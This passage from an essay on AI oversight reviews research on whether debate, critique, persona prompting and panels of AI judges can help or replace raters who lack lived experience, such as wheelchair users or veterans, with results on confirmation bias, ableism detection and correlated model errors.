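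Ali and colleagues conclude that technical expertise should serve democratic inclusion instead of replacing it. But they didn't train any model on experts' ratings, so their experiment doesn't compare experts with users. Experts also influenced the measure of success, because the language model that scored the results was first checked against their judgements, with 85% agreement. And a drop in toxicity doesn't show that the raters in the minority noticed something the others missed.

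Another of their results shows why developers shouldn't choose raters by how well the trained model scores. Black participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware than white participants did. Models trained on white participants' ratings scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings. A developer who wanted the highest score would therefore choose white raters, without learning which group judges emotional awareness better.

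### Treating an objection as a reason to investigate

A developer can also take an insider's objection seriously without accepting it straight away. They can ask for the reason and look for an independent way to check it. For example, they can test an objection about a rucksack on a wheelchair in a few minutes by loading the chair and trying it on a ramp, so they don't have to defer to anyone about it. If there is no independent check, they can show similar outputs to other insiders without mentioning the objection. If the objection holds up, they can add the cue to the guidelines and search for other outputs that contain it.

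Investigating every objection may be impractical, and sometimes it is better just to act. At the veterans' dinner, squeezing in an extra chair is the better choice whenever the chance that the small table is a memorial exceeds one in twelve, or 8.3%. In the ten-rater example, only about 9% of the answers that either insider flagged were bad, but that is still just above the threshold. If the stakes are the same as at the dinner, the developer should act on the objection even though it is probably mistaken, because doing so is so little trouble.

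An objection carries less weight when the alternative to the answer would do more harm. Suppose one farmer on a panel objects to the direct answer about putting down the injured ewe, and the only alternative is to refuse, which would leave the animal in pain. A 9% chance that the objection is correct would rarely justify a refusal, so the developer should ask another sheep farmer first.

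## AI models as assistants to human judges and as substitutes for missing ones

A developer who can't find another sheep farmer can ask a model instead. The model could help the outsider who is already judging, by pointing out what may be wrong with an answer. Or it could take the missing farmer's place and judge the answer itself.

### How debate and critique work

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and reply to each other, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. In a debate about the rucksack, one model would tell the rater that the answer is practical, and the other would object that the rucksack could tip the chair. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so that models trained to win debates learn to be truthful. Critique is a simpler method in which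 one model lists the faults it finds in an output, and nobody has to argue the other side.

Both methods assume that raters can recognise a flaw once a model has pointed it out. How well they can do this depends on which part of experience they lack. Most people can see why a bag hung behind a chair would pull it backwards, so pointing it out is enough. But if one model's argument is that a hand gesture in a photograph shows contempt for a rival gang, and the other's is that young men often pose like that, a rater who can't read gestures has to go by which argument sounds better.

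An argument that relies on a concept the rater lacks may not persuade them. Suppose a veteran writes that he can't forgive himself for following an order, and the assistant replies that he is safe now. One debater objects that the man is describing moral injury. The other answers that he is frightened and needs reassurance, which the rater already thought. To side with the first debater, the rater has to learn a new idea from a few short paragraphs and prefer it to a familiar one.

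The stakes are easier to convey, and a rater who knows them needs only a little doubt. At the veterans' dinner, the outsider puts the probability that the small table is a memorial at 5%. Evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if it is one would raise that to about 9.5%, just above the break-even point. A debater can only pass on other people's accounts of what an experience feels like, but these are often enough to show that a form or a leaflet is wrong.

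In a debate, however, one side objects no matter how good the output is, so the rater learns nothing from the mere presence of an objection. A model could raise the same doubt about a table that really is spare. Debate will make a rater more discerning only if true objections sound better than invented ones to someone without the experience.

Earlier experiments provide little evidence on this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Without a hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than letting judges answer directly. A hidden text creates an information gap, not a standpoint gap. They also cite a 2026 finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers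 from wrong ones, so at least one of the models would need the insider's knowledge.

If neither does, a debate could make matters worse. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for what they already believe. If both models regard the rucksack as sensible, the one defending it would presumably argue better than the one attacking it. That experiment used subjective questions and an AI judge, whose prior beliefs mattered a good deal.

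### Debates over contested claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people who start with strong beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 claims as true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The correct answers came from experts who had checked the claims against journal articles.

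In each session, the judge gave a first verdict and then discussed the claim for three rounds, either with two copies of GPT-4o arguing for opposite answers or with a single copy. The single copy argued for the right answer about half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the discussion.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
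| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. It was clearly better than a single adviser for people with mainstream views, but the difference for sceptics could be due to chance. When a single adviser argued against the right answer, judges who had started with that answer kept it only 49% of the time. A critique from a single model could therefore easily persuade an outsider to reject an answer they had rightly approved.

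Carro and colleagues used less political material, ten little-known subjects in science and technology. They recruited 507 people so that about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. In the main test of debate, each person answered one specific question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change easily explained by chance.

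These people learned something from the debates, though about two in five still ended with the wrong answer. Another group read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. This resembles the test for whether a rater has learned a cue or only a fact about one case. This group was right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take the result as a sign that the benefit carries over, but it is weak evidence that people could use what they had learned on a new question.

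Both experiments concern facts that anyone can look up, such as whether a mask filters particles, and lived experience is little help in judging them. They show that debate can move people away from a mistaken belief when the evidence fits into a few paragraphs. This is encouraging for cases like the rucksack and the memorial table, but neither experiment included one like the hand gestures, where the judge can't easily check a debater's claims.

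### Confirmation bias

A rater who has seen the model's answer may also look for reasons to believe it. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people can read. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of a chatbot. When asked directly, the chatbot got three of the four right. Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers.

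People were right 71% of the time after talking to the chatbot, compared with 75% for the chatbot alone. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but it helped on the questions the chatbot got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Those are the questions that matter for oversight, so the result gives some support to showing raters the case against an output, even when it rarely changes the verdict.

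The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then searched the internet for about 20 minutes. Half also received a checklist written by GPT-4.

After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was true even of those offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. The lists of suggested checks did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Domain experts thought only about 40% of the checks were likely to be useful. Ten other people who worked without any AI help also scored 73%, and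 two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment.

A rater who looked up the rucksack advice might have the same problem, because they could easily find shops selling bags made to hang from a wheelchair's push handles and approve the answer with more confidence. Asking raters to record their own objections before they see the model's view would reduce this problem, but only for raters who have an objection to record.

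### Asking a model to play the insider

The other proposal, *persona prompting*, does not involve the outsider. A developer tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 45-year-old woman who has used a manual wheelchair for twenty years, and then asks it to judge the output. This is cheap and spares real people from recalling painful experiences.

Munir and colleagues cite early studies from 2024, by Hu and Collier and by Beck and others, in which personas accounted for only a small part of the variation between real annotators. A persona built from demographic categories could hardly account for much more of that variation than the categories themselves do.

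Rahman and colleagues tried fuller personas. They gave GPT-4o the age, gender, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge, and had it judge the same claims. After a debate, these AI judges were right up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But they were no better at predicting their human counterparts. They agreed with them on 66.1% of the claims, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4o without a persona. Two judges who were right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time, and otherwise had nothing in common, would agree on about 61%. (With a single adviser instead of a debate, personas did help, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.)

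The higher accuracy helps a developer who only wants to know which claims are true, but it is little use to one who wants to know how a particular person would have judged them.

Models follow the beliefs a persona gives them. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a correct general belief about a subject, it answered about 91% of the specific questions correctly before any debate, compared with about 13% when the belief was false. But somebody has to write the beliefs down, and a developer who could list what a wheelchair user would notice could put the list in the raters' guidelines instead. So a persona closes a standpoint gap only if the model adds something the developer didn't know.

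Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in 2025 that models asked to speak for a demographic group tend to portray it as outsiders imagine it, and to make its members seem more alike than they are. For example, in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked GPT-4o for short stories about disabled people doing a job or a task. In one story, a blind woman called Emily makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of the disabled people who later judged the line called it ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people, because it praises her for something so ordinary.

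The researchers kept asking for new stories until at least two of three disabled readers found ableism in them, so the example doesn't show how often GPT-4o writes like this. A model may also be able to recognize stereotypes even if it writes them.

### Rating and explaining ableism

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, compared models with disabled people directly. They collected 175 ableist comments, mostly by searching social media for posts in which disabled people had objected to something, and added 25 comments that were not ableist. Four language models rated each comment from 1 to 10, first for toxicity and then for ableism. So did 130 disabled people and 60 people without disabilities, who each rated up to ten comments. The average ratings for ableism were as follows:

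| Judge | Ableist comments | Other comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 | 4.92 |
| People without disabilities | 6.19 | 2.25 | 3.94 |
| GPT-4 | 7.73 | 2.61 | 5.12 |
| Claude | 8.23 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
| Llama | 7.34 | 3.21 | 4.13 |
| Gemini | 5.49 | 1.78 | 3.71 |

Claude gave the highest ratings to both harmful and harmless comments, so it was partly just stricter. It gave 6.6 to a comment explaining that a certain word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled people gave it 1.33. But GPT-4 distinguished harmful from harmless comments about as well as disabled people did, and better than people without disabilities. This is some of the best evidence that a model can stand in for an insider, though it rests on only 25 harmless comments.

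The models did worse when asked about toxicity. Disabled people gave the ableist comments about the same average rating for toxicity (7.07) as for ableism, while the models averaged 7.19 for ableism and 6.25 for toxicity. Most of the models' toxicity ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those of people without disabilities. The largest differences involved compliments. Disabled people gave 9.67 to a comment calling autism a gift that makes people smart, and GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

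One possible explanation is that the word "ableism" pointed the models to the problem. That would be a serious limitation, because raters will seldom be given the name of the problem in advance. But there are other possible explanations. A friendly insult may count as ableist but not toxic, and the people had definitions of both words while the models had none.

Another 40 disabled people judged the models' explanations and found many of them vague, clinical or judgemental. For instance, one comment claimed that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light. Claude's explanation was that this showed a "fundamental misunderstanding of disability". A disabled participant explained that many legally blind people still have some sight. Only the participant's explanation would help a rater recognise a similar mistake in another comment.

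Smith and colleagues later got a more favourable result with GPT-4o. They asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist passages in seven stories, explain them and suggest corrections. The researchers then merged these responses into one set of notes for each story, and had GPT-4o write its own set. A second group of 106 disabled people compared the two without knowing that one came from people. They agreed with both about equally often (72.3% on average), but 43.9% preferred the model's notes and 23.4% the human ones. The rest had no preference.

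Readers liked the clear, consistent style of GPT-4o's notes, and some said the notes had helped them notice ableism they had missed. But style matters less in an overseer than finding the problem, and the human notes scored slightly higher on that for six of the seven stories. GPT-4o had also drafted the summaries that the researchers turned into the human notes, so some of the original voices may have been lost. The study measures how well GPT-4o finds ableism when told to search for it in stories chosen because they contain it.

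The models in both studies are now well behind the best available, and some of these failures may have disappeared. Better models could easily write warmer explanations, but it is less certain that they would notice the backhanded compliment when nobody had mentioned disability.

### Errors that models share

If one model might have a blind spot, a developer could ask several and take a vote. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using multiple-choice questions, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random choice.

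Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A model that would have suggested the rucksack is therefore likely to approve the suggestion.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much information a panel of AI judges provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, or contradicts it, on 1,000 items. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, they are worth this many independent judges:

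$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors were independent. The Dawid-Skene algorithm and similar methods recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

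Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. This is reasonable for questions about sentences, but the result can't show whether the models share the majority's blind spots.

More capable AI judges may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of AI judge shared errors, and that these errors remained correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier model.

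Discussion among judges can also lead one that is right to change its verdict. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts after a debate. A copy that alone held the correct view gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong view corrected it 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed with seven judges drawn from several models, where 11.1% of those in a correct minority gave up their view and 27.8% of those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs.

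### What disagreement between models can reveal

Different models do make some different mistakes, and Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use this to find errors without an answer key. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the answer. The method measures how improbable each word, or piece of a word, seems to the second model:

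$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(y_t)\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of pieces in the answer, and $p_v(y_t)$ is the probability the second model assigns to piece $t$, given the question and the pieces before it. If the first model's answer dates the United States' entry into the Second World War to 1942, and the second model assigns "1942" a probability of 2%, the score is 50. At 50%, the score would be 2.

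On the MMLU exam questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time. Using the first model's own uncertainty as the score gave only 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Pairing two models of similar size from different families worked as well as having a large model check a small one.

This is compatible with the findings on shared errors, because disagreement reveals only the mistakes that one model makes and the other doesn't. For one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy, the score did worse than guessing (42%) on a set of trivia questions. Gorbett and Jana also tested only small models on questions with known answers, so the method might work differently for advice.

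Developers can easily check whether models disagree about an answer, and disagreement is a reason to show the answer to insiders. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is safe. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

### Whether reading about an experience amounts to recognising it

The case for optimism is that models have read far more first-person testimony than any rater. A wheelchair user knows their own chairs and perhaps those of a few friends, while a model has trained on forums where thousands of people describe how they fell, and on veterans' memoirs, migraine diaries, parish newsletters and transcripts of Irish English. One model could therefore cover all the cases in which a developer doesn't know whom to ask. People also seem to forget how bad a hardship felt once they have come through it, and a model doesn't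 have this problem. If most of what insiders know has been written down, training on enough of it should close most of the gap between models and insiders.

I think this argument is strong for the rucksack and the memorial table, because people have often written about them. It is weaker for knowledge that insiders don't think to mention, like much of what the former gang members in Chicago knew. A model also learns from what outsiders write about disabled people, soldiers and believers. If developers train it on choices by raters who liked the rucksack answer, it may learn to approve that answer even though its training data included many warnings about heavy bags. A model may also have the relevant information and not use it, like the rater who passed a quiz on migraine and still approved the on-screen diary.

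Researchers could separate these possibilities by adding current models from several families to the test that compares insiders with briefed outsiders on fresh answers. Trials with loaded wheelchairs or complaints from parishioners would supply the answer key. The models would work under three sets of instructions:

1. Say whether anything is wrong with the answer.
2. Judge it as a person with the relevant experience would.
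3. Check for a named problem, such as the chair tipping backwards.

Every bad answer would be paired with a harmless one that differs in a single detail. The rucksack might hang from the push handles in one version and sit on the user's lap in the other, or the glass might be upside down in one and upright in the other. A model that flags both versions has learned to give warnings whenever a wheelchair is involved, and hasn't recognised the problem.

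If a model matched the insiders' sensitivity under the first instruction, it would be recognising failures in the sense that matters for oversight, whether or not it feels anything. If it matched them only under the second, a developer could use it but would have to know whose experience was relevant. If it needed the third, it would have the information but not use it without a cue, which somebody would still have to supply. If it failed even under the third, it could not substitute for a wheelchair user.

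The same answers could test the first proposal. Outsiders would judge some of them after reading a debate or a critique, then judge new ones without help. If they caught more bad answers but also rejected more of the harmless answers paired with them, the models would only have made the outsiders more suspicious.
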